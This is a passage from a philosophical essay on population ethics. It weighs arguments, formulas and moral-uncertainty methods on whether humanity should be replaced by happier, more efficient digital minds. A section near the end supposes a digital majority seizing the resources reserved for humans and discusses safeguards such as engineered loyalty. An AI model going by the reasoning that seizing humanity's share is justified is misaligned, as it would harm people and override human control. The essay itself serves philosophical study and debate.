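| 0.4% | 316.23 | 11.85 |
| 1% | 315.64 | 12.20 |
| 50% | 230.68 | 14.75 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 4.62 |

On the square-root version, complete replacement is only 0.05% worse than the best mixture, and it is better than any future in which humans get more than about 0.4% of the resources. By this standard, keeping 1% for humanity would therefore be worse than letting humanity end.

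The square root doesn't even block the 100 exchanges that Hong uses to set up the problem. After ninety-nine exchanges, one human is left with 1% of the resources, and the last exchange raises the score from 315.64 to 316.23. The last exchange would lower the score only if the resources could support more than 250 humans. Those larger cases are enough to refute Beneficent Replacement, which covers populations of every size, but the square root is still a fragile defence of humanity.

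If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, the square root gives humans 0.01%. Hong finds it striking that Shulman and Bostrom suggested the same figure, but he chose the square root for its simplicity, so the match isn't much evidence for either proposal.

The logarithm protects humans far better, since replacement scores 22% less than an even split, but it gives every other group the same protection. If polar bears are a group, as Hong's example suggests, then bears, humans and digital minds should each get about a third of the resources. With a thousand such groups, humans would get about a thousandth.

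### Neutral about making happy groups

A concave function also gives a higher score when a group splits in two. Suppose a society has a total welfare of 1,000 and half its members are bald. The others oppress the bald half until it forms a separate group, whose total welfare has fallen from 500 to 400. If we add up the square roots of each group's welfare, the society's score rises from 31.6 to 42.4. Hong thinks it is ridiculous that oppression could improve the world.

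To prevent it, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Under this principle, which applies a strong person-affecting view to groups, we should make existing groups happy but be neutral about creating new happy ones. He applies the principle to three possible futures.

1. Only humans exist.
2. Humans and digital minds live side by side.
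3. Digital minds replace humans.

Humanity already exists, so the second and third futures contain the same two groups, and the second is better. The first contains only one group, so we can't rank it against either of the others.

Hong's principle improves on strong person-affecting views by implying that replacement is worse than coexistence. But if the only choice is between a purely human future and complete replacement, the principle doesn't favour the human one. It also implies that oppressing bald people until they form a new group doesn't make the world worse, a result Hong admits is unsavoury. He considers a weaker principle that treats the welfare of groups as only one of several things that matter. That would let us condemn the oppression because it lowers total welfare, but the gain in total welfare from replacement might then outweigh the loss to humanity.

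A supporter of replacement could also change the exchanges so that each one replaces a human with ten digital minds that form a new group. Each exchange would then make the world neither better nor worse. Hong replies that we can't really do this, because we would have to treat every new group completely differently in social terms. That may be true of ten similar minds, but designers could make very different kinds of digital minds. If a hundred such groups existed, each as efficient as before, humanity's share would fall to about 1% with the logarithm and 0.001% with the square root.

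### Which groups, and since when?

Whether Hong's theory resists replacement depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which favours replacement. If everybody belongs to a single group, it becomes the total view or something similar, which also favours replacement.

Hong suggests that a difference between groups matters if it helps explain large differences in welfare. Race and gender often do, and so does being a digital mind, but having a surname that starts with K doesn't. Smaller differences can matter too. He thinks Cantonese speakers in China have a claim to their own schools even if they are as well off as the majority, and humans might have a similar claim among digital minds no happier than we are.

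An opponent could define a group as everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare. Hong answers that we can rule this group out because nobody thinks helping someone does more good merely because they belong to it. He compares his method with David Lewis's theory of claims about what would have happened. Lewis says such a claim is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and we judge which worlds are most similar by asking which of these claims seem true. The method can organise judgments we already make, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't already think humans deserve a share as a group.

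The dead also count towards a group's total. Suppose Asim is Egyptian, Brandon isn't, and the two are equally well off. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, we may have to give a chocolate bar to Brandon instead of Asim. Critics of the average view object that it too makes our choices depend on ancient history, but Hong welcomes this result because he thinks a group that suffered oppression is still owed something after its members have caught up.

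This could be very bad for humanity. If past humans had more than a thousandth of the welfare that an all-human future would contain, the square-root version gives future humans nothing, because humans have already had their share. The logarithm would still give them nearly half, if the past total is small compared with the future one.

In Hong's last objection, The Few are a handful of extremely happy royals, and The Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in The Masses or create one more royal with a mediocre life. If The Masses' total welfare is large enough, a sufficiently concave function implies that we should create the royal. The square root and the logarithm aren't concave enough, but a function that levels off towards a ceiling would be. Defenders of humanity may want a ceiling, because under the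 square root, which has none, humanity's share shrinks as digital minds become more efficient.

Hong could measure each group's welfare with a variable value view, on which extra members matter less as the group grows. He is also willing to accept the result. We are The Few compared with insects and The Masses compared with digital minds, so a rule that always favoured either side would sacrifice our interests to one of them. This gives humans a reason to like his theory, but little reason to think it is true.

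### Are ten copies better than one?

Digital minds would be easy to copy, so the ten in the running example might all be copies of one mind living the same life. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether such copies add value. He imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and dying. We can scan their brains and let them live on as emulations, each in a rich simulated world, with no effect on anyone outside. We can run either *N* different people or *N* copies of Alice, who would all have identical experiences. Copying Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan.

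Kent distinguishes two objections to copying Alice: "replication futility", the view that further copies add nothing, and "replication inferiority", the view that they add less than different people would. He finds the second hard to resist, but the usual reason for diminishing returns doesn't explain it. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we have had enough oranges, but the eleventh Alice doesn't know about the other ten, so she hasn't had enough of anything. Kent suggests that fairness may be part of the explanation, because Alice would get *N* lives and Bob none.

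The discount can't apply only to perfect copies. Changing the shade of one pixel in one Alice's field of vision would hardly double the value of the pair. Kent therefore thinks we would need a measure of how similar two lives are.

Even replication futility has a limited effect on the argument for replacement. If ten identical digital minds count as one, their advantage over the human falls from 1,000:1 to 100:1. The argument from intensity is as strong as before, and a discount for similarity may even count against us because, as Kent observes, humans resemble one another while Nozick's utility monster is unique. He also warns that people could use such a discount to dehumanise groups they dislike, and thinks any sensible measure would treat all humans alive today as completely different.

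### The case against a monoculture

MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a much more detailed theory of this kind, which MacAskill set out in April 2026 in a Forethought draft paper, *The Saturation View*. He compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost every theory of population ethics implies the opposite.

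The proof uses only two principles. According to Pareto, a world is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. If we raise everyone in Variety to the level of its happiest member, Pareto implies that the resulting world is better than Variety. That world has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

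Engineers could one day search for the digital mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it endlessly. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem. We might dislike such a future because variety helps people learn, or because it guards against our uncertainty about what is valuable. He gives several arguments that we would still prefer a varied future if we set these benefits aside.

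One argument for variety is that if you could live for an extremely long time, you probably wouldn't choose to repeat your best possible moment forever, even if you never got bored. MacAskill infers from this that variety matters across lives as well as within one. Another argument is that some achievements seem to matter most the first time. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the thousandth time is less of an achievement than reaching it first.

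A reader of the forum version of *The Saturation View* questions the first argument. He says that if you couldn't remember whether you had already had an experience, you would choose the better experience over the newer one. This seems a good reply, because part of what we want from variety within a life may be the chance to look back on it, and copies of a digital mind don't remember one another's lives.

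A future filled with copies is also less disturbing if each copy is richer. Another reader points out that if friendship requires people to differ, the happiest future may consist of copies of whole communities instead of identical individuals. Many copies of an improved Earth seem much less bleak than many copies of one moment of bliss.

### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill imagines all possible types of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each happy experience shines a light on its own point and those nearby. The first few make a region much brighter, but further experiences of the same type add less and less light. On this view, the best world lights up the largest part of the wheel.

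In the formal version, individual *i* has welfare *u*ᵢ and is of type *t*ᵢ. Here "individual" can mean an experience, a whole life or some other bearer of welfare. The positive intensity at a point *s* is the sum, over everyone with positive welfare, of

*u*ᵢ × κ(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) / *R*ᵢ),

where *d* is the distance between the two types and *R*ᵢ is how far the individual's light reaches. The function κ is 1 at the individual's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. The value of the world is then

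*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ.

*I*⁺ is positive intensity, and *I*⁻ is the corresponding intensity from suffering. The concave function φ turns intensity into brightness, from 0 up to a limit of 1. *C* is the most that each point can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region. The total of *C* is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

The draft also requires that a fixed amount of the landscape stay dark however many copies of one type we make, and that barely good experiences be unable to light as much of it as better ones can.

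A toy model in the draft uses a grid of nine cells, with weak experiences in the centre and strong ones in the outer eight. The model spreads the welfare of anyone in an outer cell equally over that cell and its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A cell with intensity *x* contributes *x*/(*x* + 1), so it always contributes less than 1.

Suppose we put 1,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 100, in the middle cell of one side. They light six cells almost fully, so the world's value is just under 6, and adding more copies could never raise it above 6. If we instead spread 1,000 minds, each with a welfare of 90, evenly over the eight outer cells, they light all nine cells and the value is just under 9. The varied world is therefore about 50% better, even though it contains 10% less welfare.

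The second condition is meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of drab minds could match a varied and happy world. One reader of the forum post *The Saturation View* objects that minds could have endlessly complicated experiences, some wonderful and some terrible, that almost cancel out. Each life would be barely worth living, but together these lives could cover the whole range of possible experiences. MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives, so he has to accept something like this, though he doesn't find it repugnant.

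### How much room is left for humans?

To apply the theory to replacement, suppose there are only two regions, one for human experiences and one for digital ones, and that welfare in one doesn't count toward the other. A region with total welfare *w* contributes *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *K* is the welfare at which its contribution reaches half the maximum. Using all available resources for humans would produce a total welfare of 100, while using them all for digital minds would produce 100,000.

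| *K* | Best share for humans | Value of best future | All digital | All human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 94% | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

If regions fill up quickly, humans get most of the resources, because digital minds can nearly fill their own region with a few per cent and humans need the rest to fill theirs. If regions fill up slowly, extra digital welfare still counts for almost its full value, and the theory favours replacing humanity completely, just as the total view does.

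MacAskill's preferred version is of the second sort. He wants the theory to agree with the total view in ordinary cases, and suggests that a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its limit. He says in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View* that a second copy of a blissful mind adds almost as much value as the first. Unless the future is astronomically large, this version would therefore give us hardly any reason to keep humans instead of much happier digital minds.

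The table also assumes that only humans can have experiences in the human region, but MacAskill sorts experiences by what they are like, not by what the brain is made of. If a digital copy of a human mind can fall in love or enjoy a cold swim just as we do, its experiences are the same type as ours. If ten such copies could live on the resources of one human, they would produce the experiences in our region using fewer resources than we do. The Saturation View may therefore favour keeping human experiences without favouring biological humans.

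Even if our experiences do depend on having human bodies, digital minds might still have experiences in many regions that we can't reach. If there were 99 digital regions as large as ours and *K* were 1, the best future would give humans about 23% of the resources, but losing humanity would lower that future's value by only about 1%.

MacAskill treats variety as a reason to build other kinds of minds. He says that a future with a wide range of human-like lives, but no AI or alien-like ones, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. Hong's principle is neutral about creating a new group of digital minds, whereas the Saturation View gives us a reason to create them. Both count against an all-digital monoculture, but the Saturation View also counts against an all-human future.

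### Better for whom?

Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. We could tell the people who lose that the universe is now more varied, but no one benefits from that.

MacAskill replies that his view concerns the pattern of value in the world, not a benefit to anyone. Anyone who thinks art or nature has value apart from welfare must also reject Pareto in some cases. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life will sometimes have a less wonderful moment than they could have had, and it would be odd for their self at that moment to complain. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, as many utilitarians think, we can say the same about people who are worse off because the universe is varied.

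A critic presses Thornley's point in *The Reified Referent* with an example. Two beings in sealed rooms will never learn of each other. In the first world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the second, one eats the meal and the other gets a foot massage that feels exactly as good. According to the Saturation View, the second world is better, though neither being would care which world it was in. The critic thinks we believe the second world is better only because we imagine somebody looking into both rooms and enjoying the contrast.

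This example is powerful, but the total view has a similar problem, because nobody experiences the total either. The critic admits to being puzzled by this, but replies that a total at least adds up things that individuals feel. One commenter defends the discount for copies differently. If two experiences are exactly alike, there may be no fact, from the inside, about which of them I am having, so it is unclear who gains when we add the second. That would support a discount for near-copies, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a massage adds more than a second meal.

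### Trivial novelties and infinite worlds

Since more bliss of an already saturated kind adds so little value, a tiny pleasure of a new kind can outweigh a great deal of it. A reader of the short version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* gives the example of an M&M. If vast numbers of people had already enjoyed perfect bliss, but nobody had ever eaten anything like an M&M, it might be better to give one person an M&M than to give any number of miserable people blissful lives.

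Suppose *K* is a million, and ten million digital minds of one kind already have a welfare of 100 each. Under the formula from the last table, a unit of welfare in an untouched region then adds about a million times as much value as another unit in theirs. Giving someone in the untouched region a sweet that provides 0.001 units of welfare would add about as much value as creating ten more of these blissful digital minds.

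MacAskill's version makes such trades rare, because regions fill up so slowly, but they remain possible in principle, and he concedes a worse version of the problem. If there is already enough suffering of one kind, adding a great deal more makes the world only slightly worse, so a single new and barely positive life could make up for it. He calls this "cheap suffering" and considers it the strongest argument against his view. If the badness of suffering instead grows without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He thinks every theory must accept something about as bad.

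If the universe is infinite, every possible experience may already occur infinitely often. One objection is that nothing we do would then matter, because every kind of experience would already contribute all the value it can. MacAskill takes this objection seriously and offers two responses. We could accept that such a universe can't be improved. Or we could use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small amounts, to measure how fully each kind of experience is realised, so that one more happy experience would still make an infinitely small difference. He leans towards the second.

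Neither response helps humanity much. On the first, neither our survival nor our replacement would make a difference to the value of the universe. On the second, we would have to compare infinitely small differences. If the human and digital regions were equally full, a unit of welfare would add the same amount to either, and the digital minds would again outweigh the human ones by 1,000 to 1.

MacAskill's theory also leaves a great deal to judgment. In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute complains that he builds his mathematical structures to match intuitions he and his collaborators already have. He acknowledges that the distances between types, and the sizes of regions, needn't describe anything independent of ethics. Fitting a theory to our considered judgments is normal in philosophy, and Hong does the same with groups. But how much our survival matters on the Saturation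 View depends on how large the human region is and whether digital minds can fill it, and a supporter of replacement and a defender of humanity could accept the same formula while disagreeing about both.

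## What follows for someone unsure which of these views is right?

Every view described so far has at least one consequence that is hard to believe, so nobody should be certain of any of them. On one popular approach to moral uncertainty, a little confidence in the total view can outweigh a great deal of confidence in its rivals, so this uncertainty may not favour humanity even though there are many different reasons to resist replacement.

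The approach treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. You may be 95% sure that nobody would steal your bicycle if you left it unlocked today, but you lock it anyway, because locking it is much less trouble than losing it. Similarly, we can multiply an option's value under each moral theory by our confidence in that theory and add up the results. The sum is the option's expected moral value, and on this approach we should choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

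Suppose a living human needs the electricity that could power the ten blissful minds of the running example, which do not exist yet. You are 99% confident in a person-affecting view, on which replacing the human costs that human 1 and benefits nobody. You give the other 1% to the total view, on which replacement gains about 1,000. The case for keeping the human then has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the case for replacement has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Weighing the views this way favors replacing the human, even though you are 99% sure that this makes things worse. The total view outweighs the person-affecting view here whenever your confidence in it is above 0.1%.

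### When the total view overpowers its rivals

Greaves and Ord (2017) argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that, in several kinds of choice, the option the total view favours has the highest expected moral value if the population is large enough, however little confidence we have in that view.

Sometimes this happens because less and less is at stake on the rival view. Suppose one human with a welfare of 1 could live alongside 990 digital minds at 100, without making them worse off. This would lower average welfare by 0.1 and raise total welfare by 1. If we are torn between the average and total views, and treat a unit of average welfare as equal to a unit of total welfare, we need about 9% confidence in the total view to let the human live. With a million digital minds, 0.01% is enough.

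In other cases, more is at stake on the total view, so less confidence in it is needed. Greaves and Ord imagine that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people per century, the expected gain to future people is 100 times what present people lose. About 1% confidence in the total view would then justify the sacrifice. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, a confidence of one in 100 million is enough.

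In these examples, the total view favours human survival because nobody would take our place. If happier minds would take our place, the total view favours replacement by the same arithmetic. That conclusion depends on four conditions.

1. We have at least some confidence in the total view.
2. The rival theories rank all outcomes consistently and say how much better one is than another.
3. We can compare what is at stake on different theories, and the rate of exchange doesn't change as the population grows.
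4. However large the population, there is a limit to how strongly the rivals oppose what the total view favours.

Many views that resist replacement meet the last condition. If humanity's survival has a fixed value, or if a world's goodness has a maximum, as on the Saturation View, a large enough digital population will outweigh our confidence in that view.

The average view may favour replacement more than it first seemed to. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that it behaves like a critical-level view when there is a large enough "background population" that our choices don't affect. Suppose everyone who has already lived had an average welfare of 0.5. Adding ten digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, the same as a human, would then raise the average about ten times as much as adding one human, so the average view would no longer block the argument from numbers.

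Greaves and Ord's argument doesn't cover some views. They set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, such as Bader's, because they don't know how to include them. They also consider only which outcomes are better, so they don't show that rights or permissions to refuse a sacrifice are overridden.

The argument also fails against views on which the stakes grow as fast as they do on the total view. For example, if we give human welfare a large enough fixed weight, each additional human we replace is a further loss. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal 2019) makes a similar point about asymmetric views. Suppose we can create 1,000 digital minds or 100 humans. Each digital mind has a 70% chance of a welfare of 100 and a 30% chance of −100, while each human has the same chances of 1 and −1. If we are more than 57% confident that only miserable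 lives count, and otherwise accept the total view, we should prefer the humans however much we scale up both populations. But if the chance of misery is only 1%, we need to be about 99% confident.

Critical-level views can also tip the decision against replacement, but only if their critical levels are extremely high. Greaves and Ord show that dividing our confidence between several critical levels is equivalent to accepting their weighted average. In the running example, the human comes out ahead only if the critical level exceeds 111. Someone evenly divided between the total view, whose critical level is zero, and a single critical-level view would therefore favor the human only if that view's level exceeded 222.

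### Can we compare what is at stake?

The person-affecting view and the total view have a natural common scale because both give the same weight to making an existing person happier. They differ only on whether people who might never exist also count. Other theories have less in common on which to base such a scale.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask whether prioritarians care more than utilitarians about the worse off or less about the better off. The theories themselves don't settle this. If we put them on a common scale by assuming that both give the same value to saving a particular life, the scale would depend on whose life we chose. This is because a prioritarian values giving nine more years to a 16-year-old about twice as much as giving them to a 64-year-old, while a utilitarian values both equally.

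Partiality to humanity has the same problem. Suppose you think one unit of human welfare matters as much as 10,000 units of digital welfare. This could mean that humans matter 10,000 times as much as the total view says, or that digital minds matter a ten-thousandth as much. On the first reading, replacing the human in the running example is a net loss of 9,000, and you need about 90% confidence in the total view to justify it. On the second, the net loss is 0.9, and you need only 0.09%. Someone partial to humanity may have no opinion about which reading is right, so this is a serious weakness in the case for acting on the total view when unsure.

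One response is to adjust the scales so that each theory has equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposes that, in any choice, the gap between the best and worst options should be the same size on every theory. With only two options, keeping the human then beats replacement by 0.99 to 0.01. MacAskill and colleagues think it is fairer to equalise the variance, a measure of how spread out a theory's values are, but with two options the result is the same.

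But these methods can make the choice depend on options nobody would take. Suppose we could also torment the human until her welfare was −199. Both theories rank this last, but including it stretches the person-affecting scale far more than the total one. On Lockhart's rule, the case for keeping the human shrinks to about 0.005 and the case for replacement to about 0.008, so the rule now favors replacement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest setting the scales without any option that is worse than some alternative on one theory and no better than it on the others. This would exclude the torment.

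### Four other ways to decide

The table applies the main methods to the same case, with 99% confidence in the person-affecting view and 1% in the total view.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected moral value, with a common unit of welfare | Replace the human |
| Expected moral value, with an equal say for each theory | Keep the human |
| Act on the likeliest theory | Keep the human |
| Bargaining, if we can divide the electricity | 99% for the human, 1% for digital minds |
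| Ignore tiny probabilities | Replace the human, unless 1% counts as tiny |

Acting on the theory you find most likely is simple, but it can lead you to replace humanity even when you think that is probably wrong. Suppose you are 40% confident in the total view and divide the other 60% equally between six views that oppose replacement. Each of the six gets only 10%, so by this rule you should follow the total view and replace humanity. If you counted the six views as versions of one theory, you should not replace humanity. Greaves and Ord doubt that there is a privileged way to count theories.

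On a bargaining approach, we imagine each theory as a party to a negotiation over what we will do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt a formula from the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, we choose the option that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

where *u* is the option's value on each theory, *d* is the value of what happens if the negotiation fails, and *p* is our confidence in the theory. If we multiply all of one theory's values by a million, every option's score rises by the same factor and the choice stays the same. We therefore don't need a common scale, and the total view gains nothing from its enormous stakes.

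The result in the table depends on measuring each side's gains from its own worst outcome. If failing to agree instead leaves things as they are, no deal can take electricity from the human, because that would be worse on the person-affecting view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no clearly correct starting point. They also dislike that, when value is proportional to resources, the formula ranks dividing the resources and holding a lottery for all of them equally, so that giving digital minds 1% of the world is no better than taking a 1% risk of ending humanity. They tentatively prefer maximizing expected moral value, with an equal say for each theory.

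Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start instead from the idea that if we are *x*% confident in a theory, we should spend *x*% of our resources as it recommends. This can be wasteful. Suppose a donor is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in the view that having children is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the theories as bargainers that can trade their shares whenever both would gain.

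The last option is to refuse to let tiny probabilities determine our decisions. In Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger promises you a reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people would keep the wallet, and we might likewise dismiss the total view's enormous stakes if we think the view is very unlikely to be right.

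Greaves and Ord reply that letting the total view prevail in their cases is more like buying home insurance. We insure against unlikely fires, and an honest inquirer should probably give the total view and its critical-level relatives at least 1% confidence. They add that the recommendations in their cases aren't repugnant, since most people already want humanity to survive. The insurance comparison also applies to replacement, but the second point doesn't, because most people find replacement repugnant. Greaves and Ord allow that a repugnant result can be a reason to doubt the method that led to it.

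### The 99.99% compromise

Someone unsure may prefer to avoid both extremes. Shulman and Bostrom offer their division of resources (99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans) partly as a hedge against moral error. They think it could also reflect people's varied moral views, or be the bargain two powerful groups would strike.

Whether uncertainty supports this division depends on the method used to weigh the competing views. Suppose, as before, that 0.01% of resources gives humans 90% of their possible welfare, and that an all-digital future would have a million times the welfare of an all-human one. If we maximize expected moral value on a common scale of welfare, justifying even that 0.01% for humans requires more than 99.1% confidence that only human welfare counts. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some methods lead to giving super-beneficiaries everything, but find it more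 plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans.

With Lockhart's equal ranges, the compromise beats both extremes if our confidence in the human-only view is between about 0.01% and 91%. The table shows the share humans would get under each of the two kinds of bargaining.

| Confidence in the human-only view | Each theory starts with a share equal to our confidence | Nash's formula, starting from each side's worst outcome |
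|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Nash's formula often leads to exactly 0.01% because humans gain a lot from the first 0.01% and little from anything more. But if each theory starts with its own share, the human side has no reason to give most of it up without something in return. So 0.01% isn't a neutral answer to moral uncertainty, and neither is the 0.1% that Hong's square-root version gives humans.

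The figure of 90% also assumes a much richer world. For 0.01% of the world's income to equal all of today's, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take about 310 years at 3% a year or 35 years at 30%. If today's income were divided this way, the eight billion humans would each get, on average, a ten-thousandth of the present average income. A guarantee meant to help people alive today should therefore promise a fixed amount until the economy has grown, and a percentage only after that.

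### Would the digital majority keep its word?

An agreement that looks good to both sides in advance may not survive once digital minds are in charge. Shulman and Bostrom consider making an agreement last a harder problem than describing a good division. A digital majority that accepted the total view would see the share reserved for humans as a waste, and person-affecting views would no longer restrain it.

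But the majority would gain at most 0.01% more resources by taking the reserve, so on the total view the seizure isn't worth even a one-in-10,000 risk of a war that destroys everything. That risk protects humans only while they, or digital allies, could do serious damage. Uncertainty might also restrain the digital minds. If they thought there was a real chance that humanity's survival had great value of its own, they could guard against being wrong by giving up very little.

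One safeguard is to build minds that willingly uphold human privileges. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making such minds a large majority and having them uphold the agreement when they design their successors. This resembles genetically engineering children to be obedient, but they point to two differences. A child would have had some character without her parents' interference, but a programmer has to choose preferences for a digital mind. An engineered child might also have suppressed desires that conflict with the ones her parents chose, while a digital mind might not.

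Even so, the agreement would have to last through a vast number of redesigns, and it couldn't depend on ordinary majority voting. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. Voting seems a clear example of this, because digital minds could outvote us.

It should also be easy to agree on preventing the creation of superhumanly miserable minds. Almost every moral view condemns creating them, and humans can thrive without them. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include preventive measures in an agreement, even if these somewhat disadvantage humans.

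### Should we wait?

Someone who is unsure has a reason to wait, even if replacement currently looks slightly better, because replacing humanity can't be fully undone, while our descendants can still choose it later if we keep humanity going. Digital minds might recreate human bodies from stored embryos, but they couldn't bring back the people who had died or restore an unbroken human history.

This reason can also appeal to supporters of the total view. If a digital civilization could last a million years, delaying it by a century would lose about 0.01% of that time. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the civilization is happy rather than worthless by more than 0.01 percentage points. A century of research could easily do that, for example by revealing that the planned minds would not be conscious.

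The same reasoning counts against rushing into the compromise. Once we have created billions of digital minds, we can't go back without killing them or leaving them to die, and they will have claims on our resources in the meantime. So keeping our options open would require limiting the creation of digital minds as well as protecting humanity from extinction.

But delay has disadvantages too. Some people now alive would die before AI-enabled medicine could save them, and on the total view every year of delay forgoes a great deal of happiness. Waiting may also close off options, because a war or an engineered disease could destroy civilization before it created any digital minds, or a less careful government could create them first. Greaves and Ord point out that inaction is also a choice, so we can't escape moral uncertainty by putting off the decision.

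Waiting is most useful when we expect to learn something that could change our minds. We can hope to learn more about whether digital minds would be conscious and how well their lives would go. Philosophers are less likely to settle, even with another century of work, whether welfare adds up across lives or whether it is permissible to favour our own kind. If only those moral questions remained open, the case for further delay would be much weaker, and people would have to choose between replacement, coexistence and a human future while still unsure which was best.
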